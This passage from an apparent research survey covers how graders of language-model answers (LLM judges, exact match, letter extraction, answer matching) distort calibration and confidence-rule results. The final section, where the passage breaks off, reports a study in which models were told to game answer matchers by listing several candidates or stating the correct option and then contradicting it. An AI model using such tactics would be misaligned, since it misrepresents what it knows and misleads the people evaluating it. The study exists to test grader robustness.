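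Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested this in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* with 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question in each language, they wrote a correct and an incorrect answer, both in assertive and hedged versions, for a total of 5,120 items. GPT-4o mini was given the reference answer and graded each item.

Wording made almost no difference when the LLM judge graded one answer at a time. It accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. When it had to choose between two correct answers that differed only in wording, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. Correctness still outweighed wording, as the judge chose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only two of 1,280 comparisons.

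Most calibration studies grade one answer at a time, so the first result is the relevant one. It conflicts with an earlier benchmark, EMBER (2025), which found that judges penalised expressions of uncertainty in both settings. Datta and Baitalik had seen a similar penalty in their 80-item pilot, where the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. They traced at least part of the penalty to unnatural or ambiguous Hindi sentences, and it disappeared after they rewrote the templates.

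Their study used one judge, one prompt and very simple sentences, so it cannot rule out a penalty for longer or vaguer answers. But *The Illusion of Progress* also used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had it grade short answers one at a time against a reference, so a preference for confident wording is unlikely to have distorted its results much.

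## Choosing a confidence rule with exact-match labels

Grading errors can affect working systems as well as published comparisons. Developers often let a system answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, and they use labelled answers to choose how to compute that confidence. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to make this choice. Under those labels, the confidence scores they chose looked much better than the models' own stated confidence, but they were worse when people graded the same answers.

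### How the pilot worked

A confidence rule is any procedure that gives each answer a probability of being correct. The simplest rule, raw confidence, uses the model's verbalized confidence unchanged. Another gives every answer the same probability. The rest pass a confidence score through a map fitted on labelled answers. If only 60% of the answers given with 0.9 confidence are labelled correct, the map turns 0.9 into about 0.6. A Platt map is a smooth S-shaped curve, while an isotonic map can take any shape that never decreases.

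The pilot used 300 questions, 100 each from NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B answered each question and then, in a separate call, estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers fitted the maps on 107 questions and used another 48 to choose the rule with the lowest Brier score for each pairing of model and dataset. Both steps used exact-match labels. The researchers kept 90 questions for testing and had used the other 55 in earlier development.

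The researchers fixed every prediction and choice before anyone labelled the 180 test answers. Two people then marked each answer, and a third settled their disagreements. The model had declined to answer in 37 cases, and the annotators could not decide in two others. Of the remaining 141 answers, 115 were correct and 26 were wrong.

### The reversal

Exact match marked 67 of the 141 answers (48%) correct, while people marked 82% correct. Under exact match, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower than raw confidence, a large improvement. Under human labels, their score was 0.103 higher (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). The answers and confidence scores were the same in both comparisons, so the labels alone caused the reversal.

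The table gives Brier scores under human labels for each pairing. Lower is better.

| Dataset and model | Rule chosen with exact-match labels | Raw confidence | Chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open, Qwen | Isotonic map of verbalized confidence | 0.186 | 0.502 |
| NQ-open, DeepSeek | Constant | 0.083 | 0.302 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | Platt map of token confidence | 0.151 | 0.225 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek | Constant | 0.041 | 0.004 |
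| HotpotQA, Qwen | Isotonic map of token confidence | 0.154 | 0.243 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | Isotonic map of verbalized confidence | 0.104 | 0.118 |

Nearly four-fifths of the total loss comes from the 43 answers on NQ-open. The chosen rule for Qwen on that dataset scored 0.502, about twice as bad as stating 50% for every answer. On TriviaQA, the chosen rule for DeepSeek did better than raw confidence. Each model-dataset pair has only 20 to 27 answers, and the interval excludes zero only for DeepSeek on NQ-open.

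The researchers used exact-match labels both to fit the maps and to choose among the rules, so the pilot cannot separate the harm bad labels do in fitting from the harm they do in choosing. Even a perfect choice would have been among maps trained to predict exact-match labels. The choices also rested on few answers, about 16 per pairing if the 48 questions were split evenly.

### What the choice costs

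At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 answers than raw confidence did, and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. In the test set, they rejected 81 more of the 115 correct answers and 11 more wrong ones. When labels mark only about half of all answers correct, a map fitted to them will rarely produce a confidence of 0.8 or higher, so the system mostly declines to answer.

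Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. With that weighting, the chosen rules lose the equivalent of 26.2 correct answers per 100, with an interval from 1.5 to 46.4. At a threshold of 0.9, where a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chosen rules gain 13.5. But that gain depends on 19 answers with a raw confidence of exactly 0.9, and it becomes a loss of 1.4 if the system accepts only answers above 0.9.

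The researchers repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, this time choosing one rule for all models and datasets. Using exact-match labels, they selected an isotonic map, which appeared to be 0.121 better than raw confidence. Under human labels, it was 0.017 worse on 144 test answers, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The interval excludes zero only if the 32 refusals count as failures. Exact-match labels therefore overstated the benefit of recalibration both times, but only the pilot gives clear evidence that using them to choose a rule made the confidence scores worse.

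### Why each missed answer favours lower confidence

A short derivation shows how a grading error affects the comparison of two rules. Suppose rules *a* and *b* give an answer the confidences *p_a* and *p_b*, and its label is ℓ. The difference between their squared errors is

$$(p_a-\ell)^2-(p_b-\ell)^2=p_a^2-p_b^2-2\ell\,(p_a-p_b)$$

Only the last term contains the label. If the grader records *s* when the human label is *Y*, the difference therefore changes by −2(*p_a* − *p_b*)(*s* − *Y*). Averaging over *n* answers gives the identity that Feng and colleagues use, where Δ is the Brier score of rule *a* minus that of rule *b*:

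$$\Delta_s-\Delta_Y=-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

In the paper's example, a correct answer doesn't match the reference wording, so exact match marks it wrong. The answer's raw confidence is 1.00, and the isotonic map gives it 0.72.

| Label | Squared error, isotonic map | Squared error, raw confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (people) | 0.0784 | 0 | +0.0784 |
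| Wrong (exact match) | 0.5184 | 1 | −0.4816 |

The difference changes by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56. The raw confidence was exactly right for this answer, but exact match gives it the largest possible penalty. With a threshold of 0.8, a system using the isotonic map would withhold the answer.

When exact match marks a correct answer wrong, the error always favours the rule that gave the answer lower confidence. Accepting a wrong answer has the opposite effect. All 48 of exact match's errors in the pilot were correct answers marked wrong, so each one favoured whichever rule was less confident.

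The comparison moved by 0.342, from +0.103 to −0.239, and the 93 answers with correct labels contributed nothing to that change. The identity therefore implies that the chosen rules were, on average, about 0.50 less confident than raw confidence across the 48 missed answers. Testing more answers would not have reduced the average shift if the miss rate and the confidence gap had stayed the same.

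On the same answers, containment missed 19 correct ones instead of 48, but it accepted two of the 26 wrong ones.

LLM judges can score answers too high or too low, so it matters which answers they misgrade. On Qwen's TriviaQA answers, a judge that scored on a five-point scale led to the wrong choice of rule in every run. The researchers then shuffled its errors at random among answers with the same human label, which kept the number and size of the errors the same. Only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the wrong choice.

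### How miss rates vary with the dataset and the style of answer

Some exact-match errors in the pilot came from paraphrases, and others from faulty references. The researchers audited the references for 52 questions and found that 11 answer lists were partly wrong. In other cases the reference gave only part of the answer, such as a river's end point when the question also asked for its source. In an example from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, the dataset's answers to a question about a former name of Beijing omit "Jicheng", which is correct.

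Answer style can greatly change the miss rate even when the dataset and the string rule stay the same. The first three rows below come from that study, which used 301 questions from NQ-open. The others come from *Judging the Judges*, which used 400 questions from TriviaQA. The last column gives the minimum share of correct answers that exact match must have rejected, given the gap between the two accuracies.

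| Dataset and system | Accuracy, exact match | Accuracy, people | Correct answers missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open, DPR (copies answers from a passage) | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| NQ-open, InstructGPT with 64 example answers | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| NQ-open, InstructGPT without examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 70B, base version | 63.75% | 83.75% | 24% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 70B, chat version | 36.25% | 72.25% | 50% |
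| TriviaQA, GPT-4 Turbo | 58.25% | 91.50% | 36% |

People gave GPT-4 Turbo the highest score of the nine models in the TriviaQA study, but exact match ranked it below the base versions of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Containment, which is less strict, gave GPT-4 Turbo 70% and ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo gave every model a score within 4.25 points of the human one, but it rejected only about a third of the wrong answers that gave just part of what the question asked for. In *Beyond Case Law*, by contrast, the judge tended to reject underspecified answers that people accepted, so judges don't all err in the same direction on vague answers.

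Miss rates also differ between datasets when the systems stay the same. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* collected answers from five systems to Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, and to TriviaQA. It used exact match for one older system and containment for the four language models. Its figures imply that these string rules missed at least 14% to 23% of each system's correct answers on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the minimum seems to be only 9% to 10%. The true rates may be higher, because the study's human labels follow the reference answers even where these contain factual errors.

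A larger regrading study shows both effects together. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) used about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets in which the model reads a passage before answering. They graded the answers by exact match, then used Qwen2.5 72B to judge those that exact match had rejected. The table gives accuracy for two of the eight models.

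| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B, exact match | Gemma 2 9B, with judge | Mixtral 8x7B, exact match | Mixtral 8x7B, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | 53.2% | 78.1% | 13.9% | 81.2% |
| DROP | 40.4% | 70.0% | 0.1% | 60.6% |
| HotpotQA | 56.4% | 88.7% | 7.1% | 84.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 52.7% | 68.6% | 6.9% | 66.4% |

Under exact match, Gemma scores 12 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA than on DROP, which tests arithmetic on facts in a passage. With the judge, its accuracy on the two is almost the same. On DROP, answers often contained the right number with extra text, such as "93.5%" for "93.5".

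Two of the researchers labelled 1,288 answers to check the judge. The judge's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human labels, compared with 0.22 for exact match. The 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is, because the sample seems to contain unusually many failures of exact match. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched a reference exactly, while 61% did on the full Quoref set.

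The judge's correlation with people's judgments was 0.90 for numbers but 0.35 for job titles, where references and answers often list different numbers of occupations. The HotpotQA sample has 92 questions about jobs and the DROP sample has five, so the judge's error rates probably differ between the two samples.

### Why a judge with only the references repeats their gaps

Before measuring those correlations, Ho and colleagues discarded 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong. The 0.85 therefore describes the judge's performance on questions with correct references, whereas a normal evaluation also includes questions with wrong ones.

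One TriviaQA question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and the references list only variants of "Cleveland". A model answered "Columbus", which is correct today. Exact match marked it wrong, and so did an LLM judge that Feng and colleagues had told to use only the references. Those instructions give a judge no way to distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one that is missing from the list.

The researchers measured this effect on 26 answers that the original labels called incorrect but their own annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges that also had retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

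References are still useful to a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with the reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 on 500 pairs, compared with 0.645 for a judge with neither the reference nor background knowledge. The study concludes that a reference helps the judge when it gives the only acceptable answer, but makes judging worse when many answers are acceptable.

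Judges also differ in how closely they follow a reference that conflicts with what they have learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference supplied. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and other named entities, it fell from 98.0% to 70.9%. The largest losses came from the judge rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

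GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ under the same test. Experimenters usually want a judge to follow the reference, but a judge that follows it more closely may also repeat its errors more consistently. GPT-4o's behaviour is harder to predict, because the effect of a wrong reference depends on the judge's existing knowledge of the subject.

### Adding evidence from outside the reference list

Feng and colleagues designed the FactForm grader to handle answers that the references miss. A language model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone. It then summarizes the retrieved passages in a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question. The model is not given the answer under review, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds.

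A judge then fills in a form with the question, references, note and answer in front of it, and a program converts the form into a score:

1. If the answer matches a reference, it gets 1. An answer that commits to nothing gets 0, and one that offers several candidates gets 0.25.
2. If it doesn't match, the note decides. The answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
3. If the note is silent and the answer differs from every reference, the judge uses its own knowledge. The scores are 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect. Answers that are vaguer than the reference or only partly complete get 0.85 and 0.6.
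4. A false statement about the very thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25.

The final score gives 90% weight to this result and 10% to the judge's overall estimate that the answer is correct. "Columbus" differs from the references, but the note supports it, so it scores 1.

After fixing the design, the researchers tested it on 998 new answers from the collection in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. People checked 400 of these answers against facts, and 384 received a label of correct or incorrect. Balanced error averages the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean shortfall from 1 on correct answers. FactForm had a balanced error of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts.

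| Grader | Shortfall on correct answers | Score given to wrong answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| Yes-or-no judge, references only | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

FactForm gives wrong answers more credit than the yes-or-no judge does, but its two errors are almost equal. If we treat its average scores as error rates, the hypothetical model from the worked example would appear overconfident by about 0.086. This is closer to the model's true overconfidence of 0.05 than the judge's estimate of 0.18.

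The retrieved note explains only part of the improvement. Without it, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still lower than the yes-or-no judge's. The note mattered most for answers originally labeled incorrect, where removing it raised the error from 0.156 to 0.214. For answers originally labeled correct, the yes-or-no judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. When the reference list is complete, there is therefore little reason to pay for FactForm, which cost about four times as much per answer.

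Evidence can also lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer. For a question about which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale, the reference answer is 8, but FactForm accepted "9" because a loosely worded note described gales as spanning forces 8 and 9. FactForm's advantage also depends on the model that fills in the form, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main test. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the 285 answers that every grader scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the ordinary judges' was about 0.050, although the intervals for the differences included zero.

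The evidence that FactForm leads to better confidence rules is weaker than the evidence that it grades better. In both earlier question sets, its labels led to raw confidence, the best rule under human labels, but the researchers had used those answers to develop FactForm. On the 998 new answers, with confidence scores from Qwen3-8B, FactForm and most of the other graders led to rules slightly worse than the best one. Exact match led to a constant, which was clearly worse.

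In that last test, maps fitted with the collection's original human labels had a Brier score of about 0.21, better than raw confidence, which scored about 0.25. Recalibration can therefore help even when some labels are wrong, provided that the labels are much more accurate than exact match.

### Moving a threshold between datasets

Feng and colleagues fitted and tested their pilot rules on the same three datasets, so the following is an inference from the miss rates, not a result of their study. Suppose a developer wants every accepted answer to have at least an 80% chance of being correct, and looks for the confidence level at which measured accuracy reaches 80%. If the grader misses a share *r* of the correct answers at every confidence level and marks no wrong answers correct, the true accuracy at the level the developer finds is 0.8/(1 − *r*).

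*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* reports figures for GPT-4 that imply an *r* of at least 9% on TriviaQA and 22% on Natural Questions. With those minimums, a threshold fitted on TriviaQA would accept answers only when their true accuracy reached 88%. On Natural Questions, the formula gives more than 100%, so no threshold would qualify. No threshold qualifies whenever a grader marks more than a fifth of the correct answers wrong.

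Suppose the developer uses the TriviaQA threshold on Natural Questions, and the model's confidence is equally reliable on both. Answers at the threshold would still be 88% correct, but the string rule would mark about 69% as correct. The developer might conclude that the model's confidence is less reliable on new questions, even though only the rule's miss rate had changed.

Moving a fitted map in the other direction, from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, would make the system too cautious. A map fitted to the Natural Questions labels would assign a confidence of about 0.74 to an answer with a 95% chance of being correct. A system that required 0.8 would then withhold that answer on TriviaQA.

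Both problems can occur under uniform grading, because the two datasets use the same string rule. With mixed grading, a threshold fitted on multiple-choice labels could be accurate and still appear to fail on open answers. If the true accuracy at the threshold were 80% on both datasets, the yes-or-no judge's error rates would lower the measured accuracy on open answers to about 65%.

These calculations assume that misses are unrelated to confidence, but the earlier evidence on answer length gives reason to doubt this. Confidence scores may also fail to carry over to the second dataset for reasons unrelated to grading. Before changing the threshold, the developer could have people check a sample of that dataset's answers near it. If they found 88% correct where the string rule marked 69% correct, the threshold would not need to change.

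## Multiple-choice items: reading the chosen option, or removing the options

The worked example assumed that letter matching makes no mistakes. That is realistic when a model replies with a single letter, but many models write out their reasoning before they choose, and the grader then has to find the choice in the text. If it misreads the choice, it can create a false difference between two datasets even when both are multiple-choice. The options also affect accuracy and confidence in ways that no grader can correct. For some questions, researchers can avoid both problems by removing the options.

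### How a grader finds the chosen option

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared three methods:

- **First-token probability.** The experimenter adds "Answer:" after the question and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability. The model writes nothing, so this method cannot be combined with reasoning.
- **Pattern matching.** A program searches the reply for phrases such as "Answer: B" or "correct answer is (B)". The researchers tried 18 patterns in order and used the first match.
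- **An extractor model.** A language model trained for this task reads the question, the options and the reply, then returns a letter or "no valid answer". It doesn't receive the reference answer. The researchers used two versions of an extractor called xFinder.

Four people read 1,000 replies by eight small models to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and recorded the option chosen in each one. The table shows how well each method agreed with them, measured by Cohen's kappa. The last row shows how well the people agreed with each other.

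| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed answer format | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.747 | – | 0.941 | 0.904 |
| Pattern matching | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Extractor with 8 billion parameters | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Another person | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

With a fixed answer format, pattern matching agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Agreement was lowest when the models reasoned first, even though that prompt also asked for a fixed closing line. First-token probability did badly on free replies partly because it measures which letter a model would choose without writing anything, which can differ from the letter it reaches in its reply.

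A fixed format is easier to grade, but it can prevent a model from reasoning in ways that would have helped. When graded by the extractor, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 72.1% of MMLU-Redux with a fixed format and on 75.8% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 37.7% under pattern matching but rose from 43.3% to 43.7% under the extractor. Most of the apparent loss therefore probably came from replies that the patterns failed to match.

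An extractor can answer the question itself instead of reporting the model's answer. Molfese and colleagues tested the extractor xFinder on replies that listed all the options and said one was correct, without naming it. With one such wording, the larger version of xFinder returned a letter for 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those letters matched the answer key. A study that used this extractor could credit a model with correct answers it never gave.

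### Errors that differ between datasets and models

These mistakes can distort a comparison between two multiple-choice datasets. When Qwen2.5 7B replied freely, pattern matching measured its accuracy as 71.4% on MMLU-Redux and 77.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The extractor gave 73.5% and 85.2%. The gap between the datasets was 5.6 points with pattern matching and 11.7 points with the extractor. If the model's average confidence were the same on both datasets, the gap in overconfidence would change by the same 6.1 points, slightly more than the false difference of 5.5 points that mixed grading produced in the worked example. With a fixed answer format, the two methods gave almost the same gap, 15.1 and 15.3 points.

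Differences between models can be much larger. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 open models to end with "Final answer:" and their choice, and graded six multiple-choice datasets by exact match on the text after that phrase. They compared the results with labels from a large judge model, which had agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. Exact match lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 32B by 23.8 percentage points but left Gemma 3 27B's almost unchanged. Qwen3 32B nearly always used the required phrase, so almost all of its loss came from matching the text after it to the correct answer, probably because the model wrote more than the letter.

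If letter matching lowered the invented model's measured accuracy on multiple choice by 23.8 points, from 0.700 to 0.462, the model would appear overconfident by 0.288. On open answers graded by the judge, it would appear overconfident by only 0.105. Mixed grading would then make the model look worse calibrated on multiple choice, the reverse of the false result in the worked example.

The string rule labeled 88.1% of answers correctly on MMLU but only 68.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two older scoring models that seem to have rejected almost every answer were right equally often on GPQA, so the string rule may have rejected nearly every correct answer there. Judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters labeled 92.5% and 95.3% of the same answers correctly. So an LLM judge can be more accurate than a string rule when replies are untidy, even on multiple-choice questions.

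How the code handles unreadable replies also matters. According to *ABCD* (2026), if a reply lacks the expected phrase, the standard code for MMLU-Pro takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, which could be the pronoun "I". Most models in that study used the expected phrase in over 95% of replies, but two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70–80%.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first applies text patterns and then has GPT-4o mini extract the letter, giving priority to the model's result. Letter matching may therefore involve a language model, and readers can't tell whether it did when a paper reports only "accuracy" on a multiple-choice benchmark.

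### A reply that supports one option and chooses another

In an example from Molfese and colleagues, the question asks on which continent people have found most Venus figurines, which are small prehistoric statues. Option A, Europe, is correct, and option B is Africa. The model's reasoning states that most come from Europe, but its reply ends with "Answer: B. Africa".

| Grader | Basis for the mark | Mark |
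|---|---|---|
| Letter matching | The letter B | wrong |
| Person following the study's guidelines | No valid answer, because the reply contradicts itself | wrong |
| LLM judge told to grade only the final answer | "Africa" does not match "Europe" | wrong |
| LLM judge that considers the whole reply | The reasoning names Europe | possibly correct |

In a study of token confidence, crediting the reasoning would wrongly pair the model's confidence in one answer with a correctness label for another, because the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in Africa.

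Letter matching is not always the stricter method. If the reply argued for Africa but ended with "Answer: A. Europe", letter matching would mark it correct, while a person following the guidelines would still find no valid answer.

People found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies, most often because the reply contradicted itself (23 cases). Of the 250 replies with reasoning first, 29 had no valid answer, compared with five of the 250 in a fixed format. The researchers also had a language model change the final choice in 1,000 consistent replies so that it no longer matched the reasoning. The larger extractor flagged only 1.9% of them. Whether that is a failure depends on the marking rule, because if a study grades only the final choice, the extractor should return that letter. Researchers should settle this rule before grading and give it to every grader.

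### What answer options do to confidence

Options affect confidence scores even when every answer is graded correctly. With *k* options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*k*, so a well-calibrated model should never give its chosen answer a confidence below 1/*k*. Without options, the model can reasonably report a confidence near zero.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions and can perfectly distinguish them from the rest. It states a confidence of 1 for those. On the rest it guesses and states 1/*k* when there are *k* options, or zero when there are none.

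| Options | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.875 |

The model's knowledge and self-awareness are the same in every row. AUROC falls because lucky guesses count as correct but have the same low confidence as unlucky ones. Comparing this model's AUROC on four-option and open questions would show a gap of 0.07 even with no grading errors.

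Researchers can correct accuracy for guessing among *k* options by computing (accuracy − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), which turns 0.70 with four options back into 0.60. This doesn't show which correct answers were lucky, so it can't correct AUROC. Free text has no equivalent correction because the number of possible answers is unlimited. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, corrects its structured-question scores for chance but not its free-text scores, and warns against comparing the sizes of the two kinds of score.

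The correction also assumes that models guess blindly, but they can often rule some options out. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) measured how much this helps by having models match several questions about one text to a shared pool of options. Elimination helped the weaker models most. On QuALITY, a reading test, accuracy fell by 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.24 for Qwen2.5 7B. The longer prompt does not explain the fall, because every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice in a control test with the same prompt and pool size but implausible wrong options.

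The SimpleQA comparison by Chhikara, in which one judge graded both formats, shows the combined effect on calibration. LLaMA 3 8B answered 4.8% of the questions correctly without options and 44.0% with them. Blind guessing on the questions it missed without options would have raised its accuracy only to 28.6%. Its ECE fell from 0.810 without options to 0.361 with them. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell only from about 0.86 to 0.80, so calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose.

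Chhikara also had each model judge its own answers instead of using GPT-4o mini. This nearly doubled LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on the open questions, to 9.3%, but raised its accuracy with options only to 45.6%. As expected, the choice of judge affected open answers more, but the gap between the formats shrank only from 39.2 to 36.3 points.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested confidence on multiple-choice questions without extracting a chosen option. The researchers presented each of a question's four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was. The answer key supplied every label, and exactly one option per question was correct, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When the model saw the answers as its own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Average confidence was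 therefore at least 0.49, compared with an accuracy of 0.25.

For the open-ended version of MMLU, the researchers showed the model a single answer and asked for its confidence. The paper names no grader for these answers, so readers can't tell how marking errors might have affected the ECE figures. No grader is needed to measure how much confidence rose when the answer appeared as the model's own. Depending on the method, that increase averaged 0.158 to 0.268 with options and 0.075 to 0.196 without them. But the multiple-choice averages include three wrong options for every correct one, so the missing options may not explain the smaller increase.

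### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options from multiple-choice benchmarks. In their method, which they call answer matching, the model answers the question in its own words, and an LLM judge that has the correct option checks whether the answer matches it.

Part of their case is that the options can contain shortcuts, which let a model find the correct one without the question. Besides the MMLU-Pro result in the worked example, their small model, trained to choose among options without seeing the question, was right on 83% of a two-option version of TruthfulQA (guessing gives 50%) and 39% of MMLU (guessing gives 25%). On MMMU-Pro, whose questions involve images, it was right on 51% without seeing the image or the question. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, for example, the correct option stands out because it is "0" and the other nine all have units.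 These results show that shortcuts exist, but a model that can read the question may not use them.

To test the matching itself, the researchers used hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, where a program can check free-form answers reliably. Qwen2.5 7B answered the problems with and without options. The table shows how well several methods agreed with the program's marks on the free-form answers, measured by Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement.

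| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.98 |

The 0.26 compares whether the model chose the right option with whether it could produce the answer without seeing the options. Most of the disagreements were problems it solved only with options, so the figure does not mean that letter matching misread the options. The figures for judges and matchers do compare graders, because both graded the same free-form answers.

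Two of the researchers graded nearly 1,600 free-form answers by four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Recent matchers agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers, like the matchers, compared answers with the reference, so this result shows that the matchers match well but provides little information about answers whose reference is wrong.

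Removing the options also changed how the models ranked. On the MMLU-Pro questions suitable for both formats, Gemma 3 27B and R1 Distill Llama 70B fell considerably in the ranking, while smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rise. The rankings did not differ significantly across three matchers, so the choice of matcher is unlikely to explain the changes. Accuracy on GPQA fell by more than 20% for the models tested, all of which are now old.

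Newer models show a similar drop in accuracy when the options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same 150 news questions in both formats. Their accuracy was 86.9% with five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three judges graded the answers. Blind guessing on the questions missed without options would account for about six of the 16 points lost. The judges' close agreement suggests that grading explains little of the rest, unless all three rejected the same correct answers.

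For a calibration study, the main benefit of answer matching is that converted multiple-choice datasets and open ones have the same format. The model writes a short answer to each question and gives its confidence, and one matcher grades everything with the same instructions. This removes the need to extract a letter and the accuracy floor that comes from guessing among options. Answer matching needn't cost more than multiple-choice grading. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, models wrote longer replies when they had options, which offset the cost of matching.

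The matcher's error rates can still differ between the datasets. Its instructions require an answer to contain everything in the reference, and a multiple-choice option can be long. For a question about which cell components bacteria lack, the correct option lists six items, including histones and the Golgi apparatus. The answer "a nucleus and mitochondria" would be right but incomplete, and the matcher should reject it. Such rejections should be rarer in a dataset like SimpleQA, where the references are short.

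*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) warns that validating an automatic scorer on one answer format does not validate it on another, and this applies to converted questions too. Chandak and colleagues measured accuracy and rankings, not confidence, so their results don't show how much the conversion would change calibration.

### Questions that need their options

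Many questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Others become too vague or have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to filter the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, which left about 5,500. From these they took a sample of 800, balanced by subject, and two annotators agreed that 493 were specific enough and had only one correct answer. This suggests that a little over a quarter of the benchmark is usable without options, though the estimate is rough because the sample was balanced by subject. In GPQA's most carefully checked set, 126 of 198 questions were usable.

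Questions with numerical answers usually remain usable without their options, but many in law, history and psychology do not. Comparing all of MMLU-Pro with the converted subset would therefore mix differences in subject with differences in format. A fair comparison uses the converted questions in both formats, but its result may not apply to the questions left out.

Keeping questions with several correct answers would cause a different problem, because it could hide underconfidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers grew, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose while its confidence fell under most methods. A matcher that has only one of those answers as its reference would reject many of the others. Measured accuracy could then fall along with confidence, making the model look well calibrated.

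Removing the options can also reveal knowledge that a multiple-choice answer doesn't show. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, tested GPT-5.4 on 200 questions in both formats. The model's accuracy was 55.5% with options and 45.0% without. But for 37% of the questions it got wrong with options, its free-form answer was at least partly correct. A yes-or-no matcher would still mark a partly correct answer wrong, so the gain depends on allowing partial credit, which the standard calibration formulas aren't designed for.

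### Attempts to fool the matcher

A model that doesn't know an answer could list several candidates, one of which the matcher might accept. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested this and two other tactics on converted questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They told two models to write long answers, to include several possibilities when unsure, or to put the correct option first and contradict it later. Four small matchers then graded the answers.

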